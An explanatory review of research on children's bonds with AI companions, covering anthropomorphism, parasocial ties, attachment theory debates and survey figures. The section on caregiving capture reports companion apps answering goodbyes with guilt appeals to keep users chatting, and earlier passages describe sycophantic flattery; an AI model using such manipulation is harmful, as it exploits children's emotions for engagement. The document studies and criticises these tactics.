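# Children's Attachment to AI Companions and What Makes It Healthy or Harmful

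## What AI companions are and why children treat them as social partners

An AI companion is a chatbot marketed mainly for friendship, emotional support, romance or role-play. Examples include Replika, which gives each user a customisable partner, and Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters. An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a chatbot marketed mainly for tasks and information. Both run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and compose a new reply to whatever the user writes or says. Children, meaning everyone under 18, use both, and some come to treat the chatbot as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Researchers disagree about what kind of tie this is and when it helps or harms a child.

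A parent can learn little from a product's marketing label about how a child uses it. In an invented example, a 13-year-old opens an AI assistant for help with simultaneous equations. The chatbot sets out the first step and adds that plenty of people find this topic maddening. She types that the maths isn't really the problem. Her friends had lunch without her, and she can't think about anything else. The chatbot replies that this sounds hurtful and asks if she would like to talk about it. They talk for forty minutes. The next night she opens the same conversation with no homework, and the chatbot, drawing on a stored note, asks how lunch went.

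Companion-style use means using any chatbot, however it is marketed, for company, comfort, romance or personal disclosure. A student who first opened a chatbot for help with algebra may later use the same product this way. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), a synthesis of expert consultations and workshops, therefore argues for looking at how a chatbot behaves rather than what type of product it is. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* takes a similar approach. It covers any system that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can keep up a relationship over many conversations, with exemptions for such things as customer-service bots. Some researchers use a narrower definition. *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, a study of adolescents and the chatbot inside Snapchat, uses "social AI" to mean a system designed primarily for companionship. A survey based on that definition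 would miss students who turn to a general-purpose chatbot for company.

### The features that make a chatbot feel like someone

Companion apps give users a persona to talk to. Samia Firmino, who spent a year researching more than 100 of these apps, said in an interview for UNICEF, the UN children's agency, that users can set a companion's skin tone, eye colour, hair and gender, and make it shy or talkative. The apps also store personal details and bring them up in later conversations. Some companions send the first message of the day, or a "selfie". *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025) reports that general-purpose chatbots increasingly offer companionship features too, though they do less of this unprompted.

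A chatbot's replies are contingent, meaning that they depend on what the child has just said. They are available at any hour, and the chatbot is never tired or busy with another friend. The replies also tend to flatter the user or take the user's side, which engineers call sycophancy. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health in users generally, argues that people typically underestimate this tendency. A child who is told she was right has no easy way to tell whether the reply reflects a considered judgement or just the software's tendency to agree.

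Expressions of feeling may be the easiest feature to isolate. Neugnot-Cerioli reports a workshop exercise in which groups from industry, charities and universities wrote two replies to a teenager whose best friend gets jealous. Both replies advised her to talk to her friend when they were both calm and to say what she needed. One added only that she could turn to a trusted adult if she felt stuck. The other opened with sympathy, claimed to have lived through the same jealousy at her age, and promised to be there for her. A filter that looks for harmful content would pass both. The comparison separates the practical advice from the bid for closeness, but it was a thought experiment, so it cannot show how much more strongly the second reply would draw in a real 14-year-old.

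A company that earns more the longer people stay has a reason to strengthen these features. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, users of some apps pay US$10–20 a month for more control over a companion's looks, traits or voice, and the average Character.AI user, counting all ages, spends around two hours a day on the platform. Other apps sell virtual flowers and chocolates to give to the companion. Neugnot-Cerioli compares this to recommender systems, the software that picks the next video, whose operators treat watch time and likes as stand-ins for value. If companies judge chatbots the same way, warmth becomes something to optimise. These incentives don't establish that any particular company tuned its product this way.

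### Why people see a mind in the machine

These features work because people readily anthropomorphise, meaning they attribute human thoughts, feelings or intentions to things that are not human, such as pets, storms and cars. They don't always do this, and some people do it more than others. Most research on children and chatbots relies on the account in *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), which proposes three factors to explain this variation.

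One is knowledge of humans, which serves as a template ("elicited agent knowledge" in the theory's terms). People can't observe another mind directly, so they infer what it is like, starting from what they know best. *Anthropomorphizing Technology* (Festerling and Siraj, 2021), a review of this research as it applies to children and voice assistants, divides this knowledge into direct experience of being oneself and accumulated experience of other people. Anything that resembles a person brings this knowledge to mind. Few things seem more like a person than something that converses fluently, and until recently a child could safely assume that anyone they were having a conversation with was human.

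People also anthropomorphize things because they want to understand and predict what those things will do. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) found in experiments with adults that this wish, called "effectance motivation", increases anthropomorphism. When a gadget behaves erratically, a human motive is an easy way to explain it. Children readily explain chatbots' behavior this way. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026), a systematic review of 35 studies of under-18s, mostly between ages 6 and 12, reports that when chatbots fell silent, some children decided that the chatbot was hungry, tired, scared or dead.

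The last factor is the need for contact ("sociality motivation"). On this theory, people who lack connection to other humans should see the same object as more humanlike. This prediction matters more than the other two for the study of AI companions, because it means that a child's existing loneliness may make her bond more strongly with a chatbot. A survey that finds lonelier children among the heaviest users therefore cannot, on its own, show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first.

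Jayathilake and Ma sorted the product features in their 35 studies by these factors. Human-like personas were reported as a driver of anthropomorphism in 19 studies, supportive companionship in 16, and help that adapts to the child, as a tutor's would, in 14. These counts show how often researchers reported a feature, not how strong its effect is. In ten studies, children anthropomorphised characters that look nothing like people, including an emu, a tree and a lagoon. The reviewers conclude that conversation alone may be enough to make children anthropomorphise a character, and that giving a chatbot a robot face would do less to discourage this than designers assume. The point about robot faces seems right, but the claim about conversation goes a little further than the evidence. Many of these characters also had cartoon faces, voices or movements timed to their speech, and the studies were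 not designed to separate the effect of conversation from the effects of those features.

### Knowing that it is not a person

Children who befriend a chatbot mostly understand what it is. In eight of the studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children saw the chatbot both as a program and as something that might have tastes and feelings. A child might explain correctly that humans programmed it and then ask for its favourite colour, or whether it feels happy. Neugnot-Cerioli reports that teenagers similarly combine "I know it's not a person" with "it feels like someone".

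Part of the explanation is that "is it a person?" combines several questions, which children answer separately. Severson and Woodard (2018), in *Imagining Others' Minds*, note from earlier research that children attribute psychological states to technologies they judge not to be alive. In a study by Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, 23 children aged 5 and 6 made up stories with a parent and with a red panda chatbot. The children credited the parent with more of a mind overall, but rated the panda fairly high on perceiving and knowing things. Earlier work found that 4- to 8-year-olds rated a smart speaker about as capable of thinking and deciding as a human in the room, but less capable of experiencing anything. *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* reports the same pattern for a bot with no physical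 body. So a young child may well believe that a chatbot thinks, doubt that it can be hurt, and know that it is a machine, without noticing any contradiction.

It is harder to settle whether children's feelings about AI companions are a kind of game. Jayathilake and Ma call them a willing suspension of disbelief, like that of someone enjoying a film. Severson and Woodard are less sure that pretence explains them, because children also seriously attribute minds to objects outside play. The difference matters because a child can stop a game when it stops being fun, but can't simply decide to stop feeling that someone is listening. Festerling and Siraj discuss an experiment with 144 children aged 8 and 9, in which the researchers had expected children to see a robot as human-like because they didn't know enough about its limits. The results were ambiguous, and the researchers wondered whether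 pointing out the limits, even repeatedly, is enough. Festerling and Siraj suggest a third possibility, that children who grow up with talking machines may not mistake them for humans at all and may be forming a category of social partner that their parents never needed. On any of these readings, a notice that the chatbot is an AI mostly repeats what the child already knows.

### Imaginary friends, soft toys and television characters

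Children had companions who were not people long before chatbots. Roughly two-thirds of children between 3 and 7 have an imaginary companion, counting both invisible friends and toys that they give a personality, according to research that Severson and Woodard review. The habit then fades, with about a third of 9-year-olds and 9% of 12-year-olds reporting an invisible friend. Preschoolers with invisible friends tend to do better on tests of understanding other minds, so the habit doesn't look like a deficit. In Severson and Woodard's own study of 90 children aged 5, 7 and 9, those who often played with an invisible friend were more inclined than the others to attribute minds to technology and inanimate nature. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that children use the same skill to imagine a friend and to sense someone in a machine.

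A comfort object, such as the blanket or bear a child clutches at bedtime, contributes even less to the relationship. It has a smell and a texture, but the child makes up anything it says.

Media characters differ in that someone else writes their lines. In 1956, Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl coined the term "parasocial interaction" for the seeming face-to-face contact between television hosts and viewers at home (*Attachment to Media Characters*). The hosts chatted and spoke directly to the camera, which created what *Parasocial interaction* (2020) describes as an illusion of intimacy. A parasocial relationship is a lasting, one-sided emotional tie to a figure who does not know the person. Brunick, Putnam and colleagues write that most children in the United States form such ties and treat the characters as trusted friends, and that companies use the same characters to sell food. Commercial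 interest in children's affections therefore predates AI companions, as does adult help in forming them. Research summarised in the Digital Wellness Lab's *New Research* indicates that parents' encouragement and character toys both strengthen the tie.

AI companions are new in that they compose replies to the individual child that neither the child nor a scriptwriter has thought of. An imaginary friend says what the child makes up, and a television character says the same thing to every viewer. Çeri and Yılmaz (2026), two paediatric specialists, point out in their review *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction* that screen time does not measure this difference. An hour watching a fixed video counts the same as an hour in a conversation that adapts to everything the child says.

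Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, which can respond to children, were a halfway stage between media characters and AI companions. *Recently Completed Surveys* describes a Children's Digital Media Center survey of parents about 58 children aged 3 to 10. The children's feelings towards voice assistants had the same three components as feelings towards media characters: attachment, personification and a sense that the figure is real.

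*What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes two children, aged 5 and 6, who named an AI-enabled stuffed toy Gremmy and put it to bed beside their other stuffed animals. Days later, one of them mentioned something it had taught her. When its battery ran low, the toy told the 5-year-old to find a charger, and he searched the house without involving an adult. This is one family's experience, but an ordinary stuffed toy could not have given him that instruction.

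Shah and Murphy-Reuter conclude that the interaction is no longer one-sided, while Neugnot-Cerioli still calls it parasocial. They are mostly talking about different things. The child and the chatbot reply to each other, but only the child has needs. The chatbot never has a bad day that the child must notice, and its feelings cannot be hurt. Çeri and Yılmaz make the same distinction, describing the appearance of reciprocity without its substance. "Parasocial" is still a fair word for the relationship, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the child gets no reply.

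### What changes as children grow

As children grow up, they understand minds better, turn from parents towards peers, and become more sensitive to what others think. These changes matter for the evidence on companions, but together they do not make children steadily more sceptical.

By about 3, children can tell living from non-living things in several respects, and over the preschool years they rapidly get better at working out what other people believe and want. They also apply this skill to things without minds. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which younger children credit robots and voice assistants with richer mental lives than older children do. However, Severson and Woodard report no significant difference between 5-, 7- and 9-year-olds in how far they anthropomorphise technology and inanimate nature, and the study of the bodiless bot also found no link with age.

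Between about 9 and 12, invisible friends mostly disappear and children become better informed critics of chatbots. Some can predict a chatbot's stock disclaimers. But in the review by Jayathilake and Ma, middle childhood is also when children begin to confide secrets and family conflicts to chatbots, and to get irritated when the "friend" forgets what they said last week. Jayathilake and Ma claim that the youngest children largely lack a protective double awareness, but this is doubtful because their own table lists preschoolers among the children who described a chatbot as man-made yet able to think for itself. Their age boundaries are also rough, because they counted a study that spanned several stages towards all of them, and both of their exclusively adolescent findings, romance with chatbots and deliberate cruelty to them, rest on a single study.

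Research unrelated to chatbots offers firmer evidence about adolescence. Between the ages of 13 and 17, teenagers turn away from their caregivers and towards their peers, and approval and rejection matter more to them than before. Neugnot-Cerioli adds that the brain systems that respond to reward and emotion tend to mature earlier than those for planning and restraint, so a teenager who reasons well when calm may not do so when social feedback is at stake. A 15-year-old understands what a language model is far better than a 5-year-old does, but she also has more use for a listener that is available at midnight, takes her side and will not repeat what she says at school.

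## Whether a bond with a chatbot is an attachment

In everyday speech, a teenager who talks to a chatbot every night and would hate to lose it is attached to it. Psychologists use the word more narrowly, for a lasting bond with a particular figure whom a person turns to for comfort and security when distressed. Most people have only a handful of such figures. If a chatbot can become one, then a company that rewrites or withdraws its product takes away something a child relies on to feel safe. The child may also be getting comfort and security from the chatbot that a parent or friend would otherwise provide. A child who is only fond of a chatbot has less at stake, even if she uses it just as much.

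### What makes a bond an attachment

Attachment theory began with the British psychiatrist John Bowlby, who wanted to explain why babies cling to particular adults and protest when those adults leave. In *Human-AI attachment*, Shu, Lai and He (2026) summarise his view that attachment is a survival strategy humans evolved for getting support from someone stronger when their surroundings are uncertain. A baby who stays close to a capable adult is less likely to come to harm. Over time the child forms expectations of how other people will respond when she needs them, and she carries these into later relationships.

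Researchers usually recognise an attachment by four markers, which can all be seen in a toddler at a playground with his father. He stays within sight of his father's bench (proximity maintenance) and cries if his father disappears (separation distress). When he falls off the slide, he runs to his father for comfort (safe haven). While his father is there, he wanders further and climbs higher than he would alone (secure base).

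In *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989), the psychologist Mary Ainsworth, who worked with Bowlby, later gave six conditions for telling attachments from other affectionate ties in older children and adults. The first five hold for affectionate bonds in general: the tie lasts, it is to a specific individual whom nobody else can simply replace, it matters emotionally, the person wants to be near the other, and an unwanted separation distresses them. Only the sixth, that the person seeks security and comfort in the relationship, distinguishes an attachment. A mother's bond with her newborn meets the first five, but she doesn't go to the baby to feel safe. On this account she isn't attached to the baby, however much she loves it, although the baby becomes attached to her.

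So closeness and separation distress alone can't establish whether a bond is an attachment. Suppose a 14-year-old spends an hour most evenings writing a fantasy story with a companion bot. When her parents take her phone away for a weekend, she mopes and keeps wondering what the bot would have said about the next chapter. But when her friends drop her from a group chat, she goes to her older sister's room. Her bond with the bot may well meet all five of the general conditions, but her attachment figure is her sister, whom she turns to when she is upset. A survey that measured only how often she uses the bot and how much she misses it would misclassify this bond as an attachment.

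### The argument that companion users are attached

De Freitas (2026) makes the most direct case for calling these bonds attachments. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, he argues that users of AI companions show all four markers of attachment. He draws mainly on studies of adults and on online posts by people whose ages are unknown.

As evidence that users seek proximity, De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app every day, some of whom kept it open while they worked or made it part of going to bed. In another study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human in their lives. Replika users also wrote of sadness and loss when they were separated from the companion they knew, after the company removed a feature for erotic role-play. Those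 who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to want the old version back, which suggests that they cared about that particular companion rather than just having a chatbot. By Ainsworth's standard, though, this evidence establishes only affection. To establish attachment, De Freitas also needs to show that users treat the chatbot as a safe haven and a secure base.

His evidence for the safe haven comes largely from experiments on loneliness. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger, mainly because participants felt heard. These are good results about mood. But a safe haven is whoever a person chooses to go to when upset, and the experiments couldn't observe that choice because the researchers told participants to talk to the chatbot.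 One figure for minors comes closer. De Freitas reports that in a survey of 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, 12% used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. Those teenagers could have turned to the bot first, or only when nobody else was available.

De Freitas calls the evidence for a secure base the most tentative of the four. In a six-week study, college students who used a wellness-oriented companion were less lonely by the end than students without it, and felt more connected to their university. Among the teenagers in the survey, 18% used companions to practise social interactions. He concedes that studies like these show effects on the rest of life but rarely compare them with the effects of other kinds of support. The survey figure seems to be even weaker evidence, because a girl can rehearse an awkward conversation with a bot much as she might in front of a mirror.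 The bot would count as a secure base only if being able to return to it afterwards made her more willing to risk the real conversation.

De Freitas draws evidence for the four markers from separate groups (interviewees, people posting on Reddit, participants in experiments, and students), so it doesn't show that any one companion user has all four. Shu and colleagues cite research in which Replika users stayed close to the app and treated it as both a safe haven and a secure base, so the combination probably exists. None of this shows how common it is, even among adults who already use companions heavily.

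The 14-year-old shows two of the four markers of attachment towards her bot but lacks the two that matter most. De Freitas doesn't say how many markers a person needs to count as attached. If all four are necessary, she is not attached, and his argument allows for many users like her.

### Whether the bond is unusually strong

De Freitas goes further and calls AI companions "hyper attachment" objects, meaning that they provoke unusually strong attachment behaviour. He reasons that they combine features that other targets of affection offer only in part. The table below gives his comparison in plainer words. A tick means that he considers the feature at least partially present. The columns describe typical cases, and he expects exceptions.

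| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | Humans | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the person | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Seems to understand feelings | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Available on demand | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Seems to have an inner life | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Affirms the person's feelings | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Unlikely to judge or reject | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Moves the person to give care | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

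Some of the entries are debatable. For example, objects get no tick for being non-judgemental, although a teddy bear can't criticise anyone. The choice of rows is a bigger problem. AI companions have a tick in every row partly because the rows list things they do well. Adding rows for physical comfort, practical help and the freedom to have chosen someone else would leave gaps in the AI column and add ticks to the human one.

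De Freitas's own evidence also only partly supports the claim. Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, including voice assistants, game characters and cars, but less than a pet. His table gives the AI companion every feature a pet has and two more, so if these features added up to stronger attachment, users should have expected to mourn the companion more. De Freitas also cites a study in which daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion did, though he points out that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. "Hyper" seems fair when AI companions are compared with apps and brands, but not yet when they are compared with pets, let alone close family.

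A strong bond is also not always a secure one. In attachment theory, people whose attachment figures respond inconsistently may become anxious about the relationship and seek more closeness and reassurance, which psychologists call hyperactivation. De Freitas suggests that app updates could cause this, since an affectionate companion may become distant after an update. So a child who clings hard to a chatbot may have an insecure bond with it.

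De Freitas notes that people are more likely to form unconventional attachments when those close to them fail to provide safety consistently. His hyper attachment theory therefore need not predict that the 14-year-old will prefer her bot to her sister, even though the bot is always free and never irritable. Her sister is sometimes busy or irritable, but she does provide safety consistently. The same bot, used for the same hour each evening, might become a safe haven for a girl whose sister has left for university.

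### When the chatbot seems to need the child

People feel moved to protect someone who looks frightened or helpless. Attachment researchers treat this as a separate caregiving system, the counterpart to attachment. De Freitas argues that AI companions can activate this system because they talk as though they had needs and feelings of their own. He calls the result caregiving-system capture.

Suppose a user types goodbye and the companion replies that it is hurt, or that it exists only for her. She opened the app for comfort and is now comforting the companion. If she closes the app, she loses a source of comfort and leaves someone who seems to need her. De Freitas cites an audit of popular companion apps in which most responded to goodbyes with tactics of this kind. The tactics kept people from a general-population sample talking longer.

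De Freitas's theory also offers a new explanation of how a chatbot might replace human company, in which a girl gives the bot the care she would have given a friend. The usual explanations are that users have had their fill of conversation or prefer to avoid unpredictable people.

De Freitas makes two predictions. First, if researchers strengthen users' attachment to a companion, for instance by personalising it, adding more conversations or having it exchange confidences with them, guilt appeals should keep those users chatting longer than others. Second, feelings of guilt and responsibility towards the AI should explain some of the link between using a companion and withdrawing from people, even after researchers control for how much comfort users seek from it. If guilt explains nothing beyond comfort-seeking, this account of replacement is wrong. He reports no test of either prediction.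 The finding that farewell tactics work on the general population doesn't settle the matter, because people with no history with a companion may stay out of curiosity or politeness.

Caregiving capture doesn't require attachment in Ainsworth's sense, though De Freitas tends to obscure this by presenting the two together. If the 14-year-old misses her bot because she pictures it waiting for her, she is in something like the position of the mother with her newborn. She feels responsible for it and gets her own comfort elsewhere. She wouldn't meet a test for attachment, but she would still find it hard to log off. The idea also seems plausible for younger children, since the AI toy's low battery was enough to send a 5-year-old looking for a charger. De Freitas names adolescents as a group likely to be vulnerable, but he infers this from general research on adolescence.

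### The argument that nobody has shown attachment

Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their colleagues reach a different conclusion in a critical review for *Addictive Behaviors Reports* (2026). Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that they examined what 12 original studies of robots and chatbots had measured, regardless of the labels the studies used. The reviewers distinguished robots that share a room with the user from scripted chatbots and from systems that generate their own replies. They defined "attachment" by the four markers and distinguished it from companionship, one-sided ties to media figures and the mere sense that someone is there.

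By that standard, the 12 studies show that bonds with chatbots can mean a great deal to people, but not that they are true attachments or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers describe a wide range of involvement, with no single path from warm feelings to clinical disorder. They think problematic use begins with signs such as losing control of the habit or continuing despite real harm, and they don't consider relying on a chatbot for reassurance a disorder in itself.

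Both sides of the argument cite a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, which is among the review's 12 studies. Dolan reports that 90% of the students were lonely and that 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. De Freitas notes that 30 of them, or 3%, wrote without being prompted that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. For those 30, the app sounds a lot like a safe haven. But the survey can't show whether they had gone to Replika first or would go to it again, and it provides even less evidence about the other 976.

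The review has weaknesses. Impram and Szabo had lost the detailed records of their original database search, so they checked each included source against published records, dropping two and adding one they had overlooked. They describe the set as non-exhaustive, and two of the 12 studies were preprints. The review is therefore decent evidence that researchers have not yet demonstrated attachment, but it does little to show that users aren't attached. De Freitas is probably right that some adults use companions as a safe haven, though Impram and Szabo are right that most of the studies were not designed to show it.

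The same looseness appears beyond these 12 studies. Mitchell and Jeon's *Exploring Emotional Connections* reviewed research on attachment between humans and robots, and Dolan reports that a review of 30 such studies found little grounding in established attachment theory. Shu and colleagues explain part of the confusion by distinguishing three traditions. Researchers who think of an AI as a possession call people attached if it supports their sense of who they are. Researchers who compare it to a pet look at whether it stands in for human company. Only those who compare it to a person ask whether it provides a safe haven and a secure base. The 14-year-old, who is proud of the story she writes with a bot, is attached in the first sense, possibly in the second, and not in the third. As a compromise, Shu and colleagues define attachment as a one-way emotional bond that a person forms with an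 AI by interacting with it directly. This definition would include her, but only because it leaves out the search for comfort that made attachment a distinctive idea.

Questionnaires can also assume that a bond exists. Waseda University's *Attachment Theory* (2025) describes a self-report scale that measures attachment anxiety and attachment avoidance towards AI. Among humans, anxiety means worrying about rejection and avoidance means discomfort with closeness. Such scales make sense for a child and her mother because nobody doubts that they have a bond, but whether a child has one with a chatbot is in dispute. A student might agree that she worries about whether a chatbot will give her the help she needs because it got her chemistry homework wrong last week. That answer would count towards her attachment anxiety score even if she had no attachment to the chatbot.

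Studies that describe chatbot users as "dependent" may also be measuring different things. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that researchers either adapt scales for problems such as social media and smartphone addiction or write their own, and that some of the new scales ask about strong emotional attachment without measuring any sign of dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another scoping review, groups six studies under psychological and emotional dependence. One of them applied a theory of romantic love to people's interactions with ChatGPT, and another linked emotional dependence with low self-esteem and social anxiety.

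### What the relationship has and what it lacks

In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) set aside the word "attachment" and ask what a chatbot provides. They use a standard definition from research on human relationships, which holds that two people are close if they influence each other strongly, in many kinds of activity, often and over a long period. Chatbots do well on frequency and duration. In one survey of 92 companion users recruited on social media, the relationship had lasted almost six months on average. Chatbots do worse on range, since all they share with the user is conversation. The influence is also lopsided, because a user may change her habits on a chatbot's advice but can only change what the chatbot says next.

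Chatbots also perform some of the functions of a close relationship. People feel close to someone when they disclose something personal and the response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. Chatbots can produce such responses, and Smith and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated chatbot replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders. Chatbots can also give advice and let people try out an identity or interest they would be nervous to mention elsewhere, but they can't provide physical help or affection, such as a lift or a hug.

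Even if engineers fixed everything else, two of the missing features would remain: a chatbot doesn't choose its user, and it has no needs of its own. In one experiment, people spent 20 minutes with a Replika chatbot, with a human online or with a human face to face. The chatbot conversations were the most positive in tone, yet people liked the humans more and found them more responsive. Smith and colleagues suggest that attention is worth more when it comes from someone who could have given it to somebody else. And because the chatbot has no needs, the user never has to sacrifice or compromise for it, and misses the benefits that people get from supporting others.

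Children don't have to support a chatbot or compromise with it, which is a serious criticism of it as a friend. It is a weaker argument against calling the bond an attachment, because babies don't support or compromise with their mothers either, and attachment theory began with babies. Bowlby's idea that an attachment figure is stronger and offers protection is a bigger objection. A chatbot can talk a teenager through a panic in the middle of the night, but it can't collect her from a party or notice that she has stopped eating. A 5-year-old's safety depends mostly on someone being physically there, while a good deal of a 16-year-old's comes from talking, so if chatbots do become attachment figures for minors, older teenagers seem the more likely candidates.

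The 14-year-old can talk and collaborate with her bot, but her sister stopped what she was doing to listen, and may need her to do the same next week.

### What a test with children would measure

Almost none of this evidence comes from minors. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of what happens when AI companions change or disappear, includes a Chinese survey of 496 users aged 18 and over and a Norwegian interview study of 25 people aged 22 and over. One exception is an analysis of 318 posts, described in Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*, in which researchers found reports of feeling sad or anxious away from the bot and turning to it when stressed. These reports resemble separation distress and the use of a safe haven, but they come from people who chose to post about a habit that troubled them.

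Findings about adults, whether favourable or not, may not apply to children. Smith and colleagues observe that studies of people who already use companions tend to reach positive conclusions, while people assigned a chatbot by researchers tend to lose interest quickly. A young child normally has a parent at home as a safe haven, so a chatbot would have to compete with that parent. Teenagers turn towards their friends, which may leave more room for a chatbot.

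Ainsworth's best-known method, the Strange Situation, suggests how to study this. A parent leaves a one-year-old in an unfamiliar room for a few minutes and then returns, while observers record what the child does. A comparable study of teenagers would follow them for months, sending short questions to their phones at ordinary moments and bad ones. After a row or a poor mark, it would record whom or what they turned to first, who else was available, and whether they felt better an hour later. The 14-year-old's data would clearly show her using the bot on most quiet evenings and turning to her sister after every upset.

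The study would also need to test whether a different chatbot would do just as well, since an attachment is to a particular figure. To test whether the bot acts as a secure base, it would compare whether teenagers try more things that scare them, such as joining a club or apologising to a friend, when they have the bot to return to than when they have a diary or a game. It would measure guilt and responsibility towards the bot separately from comfort, because De Freitas's predictions depend on that distinction.

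Separation is the hardest part to study ethically. Smith and colleagues warn that participants who lose access to a chatbot when a study ends may grieve for it, and a researcher can't reasonably cut off a distressed 13-year-old to see how they react. Outages, school trips and lost phones interrupt use without anyone planning it. Comparing those days with days when the same teenager went without a favourite game would help to show whether they missed the companion or just missed having something to do.

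## How many children form these relationships: the surveys

None of the main surveys of children covers all four markers of attachment, so nobody yet knows how many children are attached to a chatbot in the strict sense. Researchers have instead counted children who meet looser criteria, such as having ever used an AI companion, flirted with a chatbot or told one about a bad day. Their figures for companion use range from 8% to 72%, mostly because they defined it differently.

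### Why one survey found 72% and another 8%

The higher figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report for Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families. The research organisation NORC surveyed 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 30 April and 14 May 2025. It drew 719 from a panel of randomly sampled households and 341 from a commercial panel that people choose to join, then weighted the answers to match the country's teenagers. Overall, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one every day. The margin of error was 4.2 percentage points.

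The teenagers first read a definition that described AI companions as "like digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". It gave Character.AI and Replika as examples and said that using ChatGPT or Claude "as companions" could count too. It excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) included the part about ChatGPT, but Futurism reported that the survey had distinguished companions from general-use chatbots like ChatGPT. Robb's own slides, also titled *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, omit that part of the definition.

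The lower figure comes from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. In *Talking to machines*, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 between 2 February and 4 March 2026. They showed the children a list of apps, asked which ones they had ever used, and sorted the apps by how companies market them. By this method, 78% of the children had used an AI assistant and 8% had used an AI companion. 70% had used ChatGPT, and 5% had used Character.AI, the most popular companion.

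The 13-year-old described earlier opened an AI assistant for help with equations and ended up talking about her friends. If the assistant was ChatGPT, she could reasonably tell Robb and Mann that she had used an AI companion. The Australian researchers would count her as an assistant user, no matter how often she confided in it.

The Australian sample was younger, but age explains little of the gap, since only 10% of its teenagers had used a companion. Counting by use instead of by product closes much more of it. About 49% of all the Australian teenagers had used some chatbot for at least one purpose the researchers classed as personal or social. That is a generous count, because those purposes include asking about physical health, which few people would call companionship. The rest of the gap could reflect differences between the countries or the samples, or teenagers misreading the American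 survey's definition. Robb and Mann acknowledge that some teenagers may have counted homework help.

The Australian figure may instead be too low. Herbert and colleagues recruited children through their parents, from an online panel that was not a random sample, and they warn that some children may have hidden their use of companions. Only 43% of parents whose child reported using a companion knew about it, compared with 85% for assistants. Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, according to Robb. That could help explain why only 4% of the Australian children had used any companion in the previous four weeks.

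### What children do with companions and assistants

Teenagers who have tried an AI companion only once still count as having used one, so Robb and Mann also asked which of several descriptions fitted how teenagers "use or view" AI companions, allowing more than one answer. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 33% chose at least one social use. These uses included practising conversation or social skills (18%) and emotional or mental health support (12%), both of which De Freitas cited, as well as role-play (12%), having a friend or best friend (9%), and romantic or flirtatious interaction (8%). The survey also found that 46% described companions as a tool or program.

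The most widely repeated finding from this survey is that 31% of teenagers found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends (21% rated them about the same and 10% preferred the AI). But Robb and Mann asked all 1,060 teenagers this question, including the 28% who had never used a companion and could only guess. The published figures don't separate users from non-users, so they don't show how satisfied users were. The share of users who gave one of these answers is at most 43%, which assumes that everyone in the 31% was a user.

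Of the 758 users, 80% spent more time with friends, online or in person, than with AI companions, 13% spent about equal time, and 6% spent more time with the AI. These figures fit poorly with the claim by James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, that this is "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines" (*Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, 2025). Robb and Mann themselves conclude that most teenagers approach companions pragmatically. But time spent is only a rough guide to what a relationship is for. A third of users had at some point chosen to talk to a companion instead of a person about something important or serious, though half of them had done so only once or twice.

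Herbert and colleagues found that half of the children who had used an assistant had done so for at least one personal or social purpose. Advice was a common purpose, with 31% having asked what to do in a situation and 30% having asked about their physical health. Fewer had chatted about feelings or challenges (20%), or had hung out with the assistant or chatted about their interests "a bit like a friend" (15%).

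Of the children who used assistants, 28% had done so for what the researchers call social reasons, which is about 22% of all the children surveyed. Only 8% of those surveyed had tried an AI companion for any reason. In Australia at least, most children who use a chatbot socially are therefore probably using an assistant.

The label is also misleading in the opposite direction, because only 45% of companion users reported any of the personal or social purposes on the list. Herbert and colleagues suggest that children may have been reluctant to admit to these purposes, or that the list missed some uses. Some children could also have tried a companion app once out of curiosity.

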